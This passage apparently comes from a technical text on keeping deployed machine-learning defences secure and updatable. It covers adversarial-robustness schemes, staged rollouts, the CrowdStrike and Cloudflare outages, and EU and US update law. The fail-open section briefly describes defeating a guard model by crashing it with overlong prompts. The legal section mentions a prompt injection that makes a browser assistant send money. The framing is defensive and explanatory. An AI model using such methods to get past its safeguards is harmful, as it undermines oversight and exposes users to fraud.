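The drawback is that cameras with good connections also have to wait. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 cameras need 18.5 days for the download and the rest need almost none, and that attackers can work out the weakness as soon as they can read the fix. Releasing it immediately exposes the 10,000 slow cameras for 18.5 days. Holding back the key exposes all 100,000 if attackers already know the attack, and none if they don't. Holding it back is therefore better only if the chance that they already know is below 10%.

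In general, that chance has to be smaller than the share of slow devices. A vendor that learned of the attack from a victim should release the fix immediately, because attackers are already using it. Holding back the key makes more sense for a weakness that the vendor's own testers found.

### Switching between models

If identical models are the problem, a vendor could give devices different ones. Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) tried an early version of this in *EI-MTD*. MTD stands for moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the attacker's target.

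They first trained a large image classifier in a data centre to resist attacks. They then used it to teach six small models, which learned to reproduce its answers. This is called distillation, and it lets a small model gain some of the large one's robustness without doing adversarial training itself. The six models trained together to minimise

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}T^2J_i+\lambda C,$$

where $K$ is the number of small models and $J_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from the large model's answers. $T$ controls how much the small models learn from the large one's less likely answers. $C$ approximates the highest cosine similarity between any two models' gradients. If it is close to 1, a change that fools one model will probably fool another, so the term $\lambda C$ pushes the models apart.

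Qian and colleagues put the small models on six Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers). The device sends each submitted image to a controller, which picks one of the six at random to classify it. The controller sets each one's probability of being picked using a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker then picks the best response to it.

A smaller version of the game, with two of the six models, shows why random choice helps. The first two rows give the accuracy Qian and colleagues measured when the attacker used the attacker's own model, of one type or the other, to make altered images. The third row is derived from the first two.

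| Defender's choice | Attack made on a MobileNet | Attack made on a ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|
| Always MobileNet | 25.9% | 53.4% |
| Always ShuffleNet | 50.2% | 18.6% |
| MobileNet 53% of the time, otherwise ShuffleNet | 37.2% | 37.2% |

If the defender always uses MobileNet, the attacker targets MobileNet and accuracy is 25.9%. With the random choice, accuracy is 37.2% whichever model the attacker targets. The full game also includes ordinary users, so when attacks are rare, the controller favours models that are accurate on unaltered images.

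The strongest attack fooled the switching system 58.91% of the time and a single fixed MobileNet 71.26% of the time. Both figures include ordinary mistakes, since the small models misread 31–38% of unaltered images. In one test, the term that pushed the models apart raised accuracy under attack from 27.34% to 55.68%.

EI-MTD doesn't suit most of the devices that need it. Every image has to travel to the controller and then to another device, which would take minutes on a slow link. Qian and colleagues also assume that the attacker never sees the models. A vendor could avoid the network by storing all six models on each camera, but then an attacker who extracted them from one camera could look for an image that fools all six. EI-MTD is now mainly of historical interest, although distillation from a robust model is still a sensible way to make a small one.

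### A different model for each user

Zhang and colleagues drop the switching and give each user a permanent variant of the model. Their system, VeilNN, creates the variants by making two kinds of change to a finished model, so the vendor doesn't have to train each variant separately.

VeilNN rearranges a model to stop an attacker from working out what the original looked like. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, splits one layer into two or merges two into one. The model still calculates the same answers, so an altered image that fooled it before will still fool it afterwards.

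The other kind changes the answers slightly. VeilNN writes a layer's table of weights as $W=U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which set how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in its input. It replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small random change that differs between users.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the success of an attack carried from one variant to another is at most proportional to

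$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\sigma_i'}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\ \sum_i\sigma_i'^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ are the two variants' singular values. But if none of the values moves by more than a share $\varepsilon$ from the original, this cosine is at least $(1-\varepsilon^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. For changes of up to 10%, that is 0.98, so the formula predicts almost no protection. The protection that the researchers measured must come from larger changes or from effects that the formula leaves out.

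With VeilNN's recommended settings, an average of 49.19% of attacks failed on other users' variants, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71% across the five attack methods. The paper's conclusion describes this as a 49.19% average cut in the attack success rate, which is accurate only if every attack would otherwise have worked. Retraining a separate model for each user helped slightly less. Across different limits on how much an attack could change the image, 29.83–44.29% of attacks failed with retraining, compared with 35.29–56.92% with VeilNN.

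The protection depends on keeping the original model secret. An attacker with one user's variant succeeded against other users 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for an attacker with the original. A vendor that has already sold 100,000 identical cameras has shipped the original to every buyer, so it would have to train a new model before making variants.

An attacker may also be able to work out the original by combining several variants. If the random changes are independent, averaging the weights of 25 variants reduces the error to about a fifth of a single variant's. Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and intend the rearranged layers to make the variants hard to line up. In their main tests, however, the attacker had either one variant or the original, not several variants to combine.

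An attacker may also get more than one try. If each image has a 45.51% chance of working on another camera, three images would give an 84% chance that at least one works, provided the chances are independent. They probably aren't, so the real figure should be lower. In these tests, an attack succeeded if it caused any wrong answer. Making a door camera mistake someone for a particular person is harder, and such attacks may carry over less well between variants.

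Models with different designs seem to share fewer weaknesses. In Qian and colleagues' results, attacks made on a design outside the six raised the models' error rates by 8–24 percentage points over their error rates on unaltered images. When the attacker used the same design as the defender, the increase was 32–48 points. To get this much variety, a vendor would have to train and maintain several designs.

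### The cost of many versions

A vendor doesn't need a separate variant for every user to get most of the benefit against an attacker with one device. Suppose it makes $V$ variants and gives each to an equal share of the fleet. An altered image made on one camera works on all cameras with the same variant and, using Zhang and colleagues' figure, on 45.51% of the others. The share of the fleet on which it works is then

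$$\frac{1}{V}+\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)\times 0.4551.$$

| Variants in the fleet | Share of cameras on which the image works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 72.8% |
| 10 | 51.0% |
| One per camera | 45.5% |

Ten variants provide 90% of the possible reduction, but an attacker could collect all ten by buying about 29 cameras at random, then prepare an image for each variant. If every camera has its own variant, the attacker can never be sure of having the right one.

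Variants also make updates slower, because each variant needs its own difference file or adapter. If a base station takes 18.5 days to broadcast one 10 MB adapter to 1,000 cameras, it would take 185 days to broadcast ten different adapters and about 51 years to send each camera its own. A rule file needs only one broadcast, because the same rules work with every variant.

Testing takes longer too. If rerunning the known attacks takes two hours, ten variants on five types of chip need 100 hours of computing, although the vendor can run many tests at once. With 100,000 variants, the vendor could test only a sample. If 300 randomly chosen variants all pass, probably fewer than 1% of all the variants would fail, but that could still mean hundreds of faulty cameras.

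The variants are also less accurate. VeilNN's variants lose an average of 3.29% accuracy, which would mean roughly 33 more mistakes on a camera that processes 1,000 images a day. That is about twice the loss from adding Dai and colleagues' penalty to a model's initial training.

Replacing the variants with every update would make an attacker's old copies less useful, but an attacker who still owns a camera would receive the new variant too. Most vendors would probably do better to put the same effort into getting a fix onto the slowest devices. Variants make more sense for products that have good connections and protect valuable targets, such as door cameras in banks, where the vendor can afford to test each variant.

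## Releasing in stages and recovering from a faulty update

A digital signature shows that an update came from the vendor, but a signed update can still crash every device. Testing before release catches many faults, including lost protection against old attacks. But no laboratory can reproduce every combination of chip, settings and surroundings in a large fleet, so some faults appear only after customers install the update.

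In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small group of devices first and widens the group only if nothing fails. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from American and Australian government agencies, recommends roughly this order:

1. **Internal release.** The vendor's own staff use the update.
2. **Test group.** A small number of customers receive it. Engineers often call them the canary group.
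3. **Wider rings.** The vendor sends the update to larger and larger groups as its confidence grows.
4. **Automatic stop.** If something goes wrong at any stage, the system halts the rollout.
5. **Reversion.** The vendor returns the affected devices to an earlier version.

The vendor needs health signals, which are measurements that show whether an update is working. For a camera, these could include restarts, processing time per image and the share of images that the guard blocks. A crashed camera can't report the crash, so the vendor also has to count the cameras that stop reporting. Some will stop for reasons unrelated to the update, and similar cameras on the old version show how many to expect in the test group.

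Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, which filters and delivers traffic for websites, releases software in stages. Before a release, each team decides which measurements would show success or failure, how the rollout will proceed and what to do if it fails. The system checks these measurements at every stage and automatically starts reverting the release if they are bad.

The test group should include every kind of device. Suppose 200 of a vendor's 100,000 cameras have an unusual chip. A random test group of 1,000 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them, so an update that breaks that chip could pass unnoticed. The agencies' guide also mentions differences in firmware, connection speed and location.

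### The cost of waiting

Staging leaves most devices exposed to the new attack while the vendor watches the first few. Suppose the vendor of the 100,000 cameras has a fix ready, and each camera installs it as soon as the vendor offers it. Suppose also that a faulty update breaks every camera that installs it, and that the vendor stops the rollout as soon as the fault shows.

| Rollout | Extra exposure to the attack | Cameras broken if the fault shows within an hour | Cameras broken if it shows after 36 hours |
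|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% for two hours, 10% for four hours, then everyone | 23,250 device-days | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% for a day, 10% for a day, then everyone | 189,000 device-days | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% for three days, 10% for four days, then everyone | 657,000 device-days | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a broken camera takes ten days to repair, the six-hour rollout prevents 990,000 device-days of broken cameras whenever the update has a fault that shows quickly. Assuming a day with a broken camera is no worse than a day with an exposed one, the six-hour rollout is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 2.3%. Extending the rollout to two days helps only with slower faults, and the chance of one would have to be at least 18% for the extension to be worthwhile.

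A broken camera is usually worse than an exposed one, because an exposed camera still works normally until someone attacks it. If one day with a broken camera is as bad as ten days with an exposed one, those thresholds fall to about 0.2% and 1.8%. They rise again if the attack is already widespread.

The vendor can avoid some of the delay by sending the file to every camera immediately and staging only the command to switch to it. A camera that needs 18.5 days to download an adapter can then start on the first day, and if the vendor finds a fault in the meantime, it doesn't send the command.

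### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects attacks on company computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services.

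CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of Falcon update. New versions of the program, including its machine-learning models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of the other kind, Rapid Response Content, which consisted of patterns for recognising new attack techniques.

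Channel File 291 contained such patterns. It was configuration data, much like an adversarial defence's rule file, so the outage was not a failure of an AI model.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024, the company had added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The patterns for detecting these attacks had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every pattern released before July accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

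The mismatch got past several checks:

- The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field.
- The new type of pattern passed a stress test in March, and the first four patterns then worked on customers' machines.
- A program called the Content Validator checked new patterns against the definition, so it also expected 21 values.
- CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern in the part of Falcon that would read it.

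On 19 July, one of two new patterns required a particular value in the 21st field. Falcon's list had only 20 fields, so the software tried to read past the end. Because Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. If Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices is right, the file affected an average of about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it but, as Tom's Guide reported, couldn't help those already stuck in a restart loop. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that someone had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand, unless the organisation's administrator could automate it.

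By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of online Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its previous level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was mostly complete.

CrowdStrike was using the update to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm. The crashes began soon after the file arrived, so a short trial on a small group of computers would almost certainly have revealed them.

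CrowdStrike afterwards changed Falcon to check the length of the list before reading from it, and wrote tests that require a specific value in every field. It also began releasing patterns to a test group and then to wider rings, with time at each stage to check for crashes, slow performance and false alarms. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and enter a safe mode.

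Customers can now set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a group of machines on one version of the patterns. But a hospital that updates its most important machines last leaves them exposed to new attacks for longest. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warned that Falcon would become less effective over time if customers paused its updates.

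### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is more relevant to adversarial defences because it involved a machine-learning classifier. The classifier scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can use the score to block bots. It reads a feature file that lists the request characteristics it uses. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because attackers change their bots quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

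At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produced the file. The program that requested the list of features then began to receive duplicates from a second part of the database. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory in advance for at most 200, a limit that the new file exceeded.

The company was moving customers from an older version of its proxy, the software that handles web requests, to a newer one, and the two versions failed differently.

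| | Newer proxy | Older proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the oversized file | The program crashed | It gave all traffic a bot score of zero |
| Effect on customers who blocked bots | Visitors saw an error page | They blocked many human visitors as bots |
| Effect on customers who didn't use bot scores | Errors on any traffic that depended on the bot detector | None |
| Visible in a count of server errors | Yes | No |

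A failure like the older proxy's would be easier to miss in an adversarial defence. A monitoring system that checks only for crashes and errors would report a door camera as healthy even if its defence were rejecting everyone.

The faults came and went at first because the engineers were changing the database gradually, and each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes how a website could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page went down at the same time for an unrelated reason.

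By 13:37, they were confident that the file was responsible and were working to restore an earlier one. They stopped generating new files at 14:24 and had a good file on the whole network by 14:30. A system that rejected the bad file and kept using the previous one would have avoided most of the three-hour disruption.

ThousandEyes saw some organisations redirect their visitors around Cloudflare without waiting for a fix, which made their sites available again but without its bot detection. Some kept bypassing Cloudflare for 24 hours or longer after the fix, so the faulty update left them without that protection for much longer than the outage lasted. A camera's owner might likewise turn off a guard that has locked them out, then forget to turn it on again.

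### A second outage and the reforms

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of the outage that day, its servers needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers gradually raised the limit from 128 KB to 1 MB. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off with a system that sent the change to every server within seconds.

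Turning the tool off triggered a years-old bug. The engineers used an emergency switch that had never before disabled that type of rule, and the older proxy then tried to read a result that no longer existed. The failure affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served and lasted 25 minutes. The newer proxy was not affected this time.

The protective change was probably safe to release gradually. The fault came from a small supporting change that seemed too minor to need the same care. Vendors should test their emergency switches regularly, since an untested one can cause a second failure during the first.

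After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes in stages, but it hadn't finished this work by December. It then made the work its highest priority. Cloudflare argued that sending a change everywhere almost instantly is useful but rarely necessary, and said it would treat configuration as cautiously as program code.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) reports that the work is complete. A system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverts them automatically if health signals are bad. Staged releases can still be frequent. One Cloudflare system, which updates free customers first, started more than 50 rollouts in a week. The company says the reforms would have prevented both outages, which seems plausible, although this is its own assessment.

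One of the reforms caused another outage before the work was finished. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a program meant to automate the removal of internet addresses when customers requested it. A mistake in the program's own request made it select every block of addresses in the service, not just those awaiting removal. It withdrew the blocks gradually, and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

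The gradual pace limited the damage, but nothing stopped the program automatically. Cloudflare plans to add a check that halts a change if it affects too much too quickly. Recovery took much longer than stopping the program because some customers had lost the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring those settings more than four hours later.

An adversarial defence could have the same problem if the vendor restores only part of its configuration. For example, a vendor that restores a guard's old weights must also restore the threshold used with them. The vendor should save the whole working configuration as one package and practise restoring it.

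### Checks on the device

A threshold is only a few bytes long, but if a vendor sends it to everyone at once, a typing mistake that turns 0.71 into 0.071 could make every guard block most harmless inputs. Treating configuration as code means giving the threshold a version history, a reviewer, tests and a staged rollout, even if each stage lasts only an hour.

The device should also check the update for itself. CrowdStrike's validator approved a pattern that the program on customers' computers couldn't process, because the two disagreed about the number of inputs. Cloudflare responded to its outage in November by planning to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Before a camera switches to a new guard, it could make four checks:

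1. The file is the right size and has the number of inputs that the installed program supplies.
2. The threshold is within a range that the vendor set in advance.
3. The guard runs within the memory and time available.
4. The guard gives the expected answers on a few test images sent with the update.

The fourth check can also catch mistakes in converting the model for a particular chip. It is only meant to catch obvious faults, because a few images can't show whether the guard resists attacks. If any check fails, the camera should keep the last working version and report the reason to the vendor.

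Going back to the last working version also restores the weakness the update was meant to fix. The vendor can reduce this problem by sending each part of the update separately. If a rule and a new guard arrive at the same time and only the guard is faulty, the camera can go back to the old guard and keep the rule.

### Whether a failed defence blocks or admits inputs

Sometimes no working version is available, and the device has to either admit inputs without checking them (failing open) or block them all (failing closed). Cloudflare now uses the last working configuration if it can, and chooses between failing open and failing closed only if it can't. If its bot detector had no usable configuration, it would admit the traffic, because customers would rather serve a few bots than have their websites go down.

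The choice depends partly on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that are attacks while the defence is down, $c_a$ the cost of admitting an attack and $c_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless input. Admitting everything costs less if

$$q<\frac{c_b}{c_a+c_b}.$$

Suppose admitting an intruder costs a door camera's owner $5,000 on average, and refusing a legitimate visitor costs $20. Admitting everyone is then cheaper than refusing everyone if fewer than about 0.4% of visitors are attackers. Most doors would meet that condition on an ordinary day. But burglars who learn that the defence is down will come while it is, so the vendor should base the decision on the share of attackers expected during a known failure. For a language model that might give instructions for a biological weapon, one attack could do so much harm that blocking is better even if attacks are extremely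 rare.

An attacker may also cause the failure on purpose. If a guard crashes on very long prompts and the system then admits them, an attacker can jailbreak the system by making the prompt longer. The vendor needs a separate rule for individual inputs, and it is usually safer to block any input that the guard can't process. A fault that affects nearly every input is more likely to come from an update, and the device can return to the previous version.

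Application developers sometimes have to make this choice themselves. Microsoft advises developers using its Azure OpenAI service to check that the content filter's result contains no error. An application that checks only whether the filter blocked something could treat a failed check as a safe answer.

Vendors should decide all this before release. During an outage, the engineers may not know whether they are under attack, as happened at Cloudflare in November, and the people who understand the product may be asleep.

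### A separate stop signal for false positives

A guard can block too many inputs without crashing, and it may even use less battery because the protected model has fewer inputs to process. The vendor therefore needs to stop the rollout if the share of blocked inputs rises too far, even when there are no errors.

Suppose 1,000 cameras in a test group each process 1,000 images a day, and an update raises the share of images the guard blocks from 0.5% to 0.8%. The group processes about 42,000 images in the first hour, so the number blocked rises from roughly 208 to 333. If the images were independent, chance alone would rarely change the hourly count by more than about 30, so a rule that stops the rollout when blocking rises by a third would detect the fault within an hour. The cameras would need to send only counts, so their owners' pictures could stay private.

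Attacks are usually rare, so 125 more an hour across 1,000 private homes would be surprising, though some of the extra blocked images could be attacks that the old guard missed. With a guard against prompt injections, the vendor might see a real increase if many devices visit the same malicious page. In that case, someone should read a sample of the blocked inputs, if the owners allow it, before the vendor restarts the rollout.

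Some false positives take longer to appear. A guard that mistakes headlights for an attack will do well until it gets dark, and one that blocks tax questions may cause few complaints until the filing deadline. The vendor should therefore keep monitoring for false positives after the update reaches the last ring, and be able to revert it weeks later.

The opposite fault, a guard that has stopped blocking anything, needs a different signal because it produces no false positives and few complaints. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost one of its sources of information and became less accurate at detecting spam, while email kept arriving normally. To find such faults, the vendor can regularly run known attacks against a few of its own devices running the same version. It should also stop the rollout if the share of blocked inputs suddenly falls.

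### Recovery without an operator

Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed were in offices, where someone nearby could repair them, but a camera on a mountain has nobody nearby. If 10,000 remote cameras stop working and each technician can visit eight a day, ten technicians would need 125 working days, or about six months, to repair them all. The agencies' guide recommends planning more carefully for systems that can't revert automatically.

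A device can recover from most crashes by itself if it keeps the old version and counts failed starts:

1. Before starting the new version, the device adds one to a counter that survives a restart.
2. A separate timer restarts the device if the new version stops responding.
3. If the new version runs for ten minutes and passes its checks, the device sets the counter back to zero and accepts the version as working.
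4. If the counter reaches three first, the device starts the old version and reports the failure when it can.

The program that downloads updates should not depend on the defence, because a faulty defence that inspects everything a camera receives might block its own replacement. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November, when one of its own security products, which it used to check logins to its control panel, failed and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings.

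Automatic recovery also gives attackers another way to bring back an old weakness. Someone who can reach a camera's power cable could interrupt the power three times to make the camera start the previous version, without forging or replaying any file. The device can limit this by reverting automatically only during the trial of a new version. After that, reverting should require a newly signed instruction from the vendor. An attacker could still force a return during the trial, so the vendor should investigate if a camera reverts while others of the same type don't.

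Quick recovery makes it safer to release urgent fixes quickly. The earlier calculation assumed that a broken camera took ten days to repair. If it instead recovers by itself within an hour, and a day broken counts as much as ten days exposed, even the six-hour rollout is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault that shows quickly is more than 56%. The vendor could then reasonably send an urgent fix to everyone at once, provided the cameras can detect any fault in it. They can detect a crash, but a camera may not detect that it is failing to recognise its owner.

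## Legal duties to supply updates and limits on changing approved products

Depending on the product, the law can require a vendor to fix a known weakness, to get approval before changing a product that has passed an assessment, or both.

| Product | Duty to fix weaknesses | Limit on changes |
|---|---|---|
| Door camera in the EU | Cyber Resilience Act | New assessment after a substantial modification |
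| Car in the EU | Vehicle approval rules | UN Regulation No. 156 |
| Medical imaging device in the EU | Medical device law, and later the AI Act | Approval of significant changes |
| Medical imaging device in the US | Federal law on connected medical devices | New review, unless an approved plan covers the change |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), governs the security of connected hardware and software, including phones and door cameras. It excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own laws. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that the Act also usually excludes software that runs only on a provider's servers. It therefore probably exempts a hosted chatbot but not a language model installed on a phone.

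The act applies in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even in products sold earlier |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including support periods and security updates |

The July guidance is not binding and left these dates unchanged, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre confirms in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that the reporting duty has begun. A vendor must now report an exploited weakness in its cameras, but the act does not yet require it to supply a fix.

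Cameras first placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the update duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The cutoff applies to each individual camera, so one designed in 2025 but first supplied in 2028 must comply.

From December 2027, the vendor's main duties are as follows:

- **Support period.** The vendor must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If people normally use the product for longer, the support period should be longer too.
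- **Fixes.** The vendor must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and normally supply security updates free of charge.
- **Installation.** Where suitable, devices must install security updates automatically by default. The owner can postpone them or opt out.
- **Separate updates.** Where technically feasible, security updates must come separately from new features.
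- **Availability.** Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

Automatic installation and separate updates should help most with owners who avoid major new versions, as some iPhone owners did with iOS 26. But the act sets no fixed deadline for building a fix or getting it onto devices. The rule on automatic updates also doesn't cover products whose users wouldn't expect them, such as factory equipment whose restart could interrupt work.

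The reporting deadlines are much more exact. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a vendor that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due within two weeks of having a fix or other corrective measure ready. If a vendor learns of an attack at noon on 1 March and releases a fix on 20 March, its deadlines are noon on 2 March, noon on 4 March and 3 April. The vendor must also inform the affected users.

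These reports go to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team can delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons, for instance during a coordinated disclosure.

A customer complaint or a media report can trigger the reporting deadline, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Under the Commission's test, the deadline starts running once an initial assessment gives the vendor a reasonable degree of certainty that a reportable event has occurred. At launch, the reporting platform didn't record when the vendor reached that certainty, so the vendor should keep its own record.

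### Whether an adversarial attack counts as a vulnerability

The answer depends on three definitions in the act, each narrower than the one before.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit |
| Exploitable vulnerability | One that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | One that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission |

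An attack can reveal a vulnerability, though it isn't one itself. If a printed pattern makes a door camera accept a stranger, the camera has a susceptibility that an intruder can exploit. The act's introductory text also lists "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" as examples of AI-specific vulnerabilities. That passage concerns risk assessments for high-risk AI systems, but the same weakness would presumably count as a vulnerability in an ordinary camera too.

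One argument against this reading is that vendors might be unable to sell any image classifier if every adversarial image counted as proof of an exploitable vulnerability. The act requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and nobody can remove all of a learned model's mistakes.

The second definition resolves much of this objection, and the act also ties the requirement to the vendor's risk assessment. An attack that needs to control every pixel may work only in a laboratory, because a burglar can't edit the picture inside someone else's camera. An attack that works with a printed pattern at a real door is harder to dismiss, even if no complete fix exists. The vendor could at least add a PIN or another safeguard.

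The definitions apply less clearly to jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks the model on their own phone has the owner's permission, so the vendor probably has no duty to report the jailbreak as active exploitation. The jailbreak could still count as a vulnerability if the same prompt let another person misuse the phone. A prompt injection that makes a browser assistant send money to an attacker fits all three definitions much better.

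Publishing an attack doesn't by itself trigger mandatory reporting. The act's introductory text excludes vulnerabilities that researchers find through good-faith testing, although the vendor may still have to fix them. If a criminal then uses the published attack, the vendor must report it once it becomes aware of that use.

The act is probably best read to mean that a practical attack on someone else's device reveals a vulnerability, while a laboratory result may not. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated that it may issue guidance on how the act and the AI Act interact.

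### Security updates and substantial modifications

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified product counts as new and needs a new assessment. An update that only lowers the security risk usually isn't a substantial modification.

SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* explains that even a small change can be substantial, depending on its effect. A vendor that lowers a guard's threshold to block a new attack is probably making an ordinary security update, but raising the threshold to reduce complaints might admit attacks that the assessed version blocked.

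Retraining could cause the same problem by accident. If a model gains resistance to recoloured images but loses resistance to warped ones, the update may increase the overall risk even though it was meant to improve security. The vendor therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to rerun old attacks. Orrick adds that vendors can't just repeat the same tests, and must review whether new threats require new ones.

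If a modification is substantial, the vendor need not repeat tests or documentation for unaffected parts. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the guidance for reducing the risk that routine fixes create disproportionate work.

### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for certain attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail.

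The article gives no minimum robust accuracy. A strict standard would be hard to meet, since the best model in Dai and colleagues' main experiment classified only 37% of images correctly under the worst of four attacks. The word "appropriate" allows other protections, such as limiting who can submit images or having a person check the result, but it makes compliance harder to predict.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

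A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the necessary protection. Medical devices can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

The AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification: a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment. Article 43 explicitly exempts changes planned and documented in advance for systems that continue to learn after sale. The general definition suggests that planned changes are also exempt when the vendor retrains a model in a laboratory.

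### Cars

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to vehicles in the EU and other places that apply it. An authority must certify the maker's update process as well as approve the vehicle. For each update, the maker has to:

1. identify the affected vehicles and systems;
2. check whether the update affects safety or any system that an authority has approved;
3. obtain an extended or new approval if the update requires one;
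4. record the change;
5. inform the vehicle's user about the update.

A vehicle that receives updates over a network must have enough power to complete the update, and must restore a previous software version or enter a safe state if the installation fails.

Suppose a sticker makes a car read a 50 km/h sign as 80. Retraining the sign reader could change the performance of an approved speed-assistance system, so the maker may need the authority to approve the update. Warning drivers would be quicker but wouldn't fix the weakness.

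### A medical imaging device

A hospital might use software that reads chest X-rays and moves patients with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list. An attacker on the hospital's network could alter an X-ray to hide a collapsed lung, so the software includes a guard that checks images for signs of alteration. If the guard finds any, the software leaves the patient's place in the list unchanged and displays a warning.

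In the United States, makers seeking authorisation for a connected medical device must have a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. But a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness can require a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA advises that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, generally doesn't need one.

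A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a later update follows the authorised plan, the vendor can release it without another submission.

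The likely treatment of different defence updates is as follows, although the FDA would judge the actual device:

| Update | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only images signed by the hospital's scanners | Possibly no submission | It only strengthens security, provided that every scanner can sign |
| Move the guard's threshold within a stated range | Change control plan | The vendor can test the range beforehand |
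| Retrain the guard on a new attack | Change control plan | The method and release tests stay the same |
| Retrain the diagnostic model with the same design and purpose | Plan, if the model still meets its accuracy limits | It could start missing collapsed lungs |
| Add smoothing that the plan doesn't mention | New review | It could erase the faint edge of a collapsed lung |
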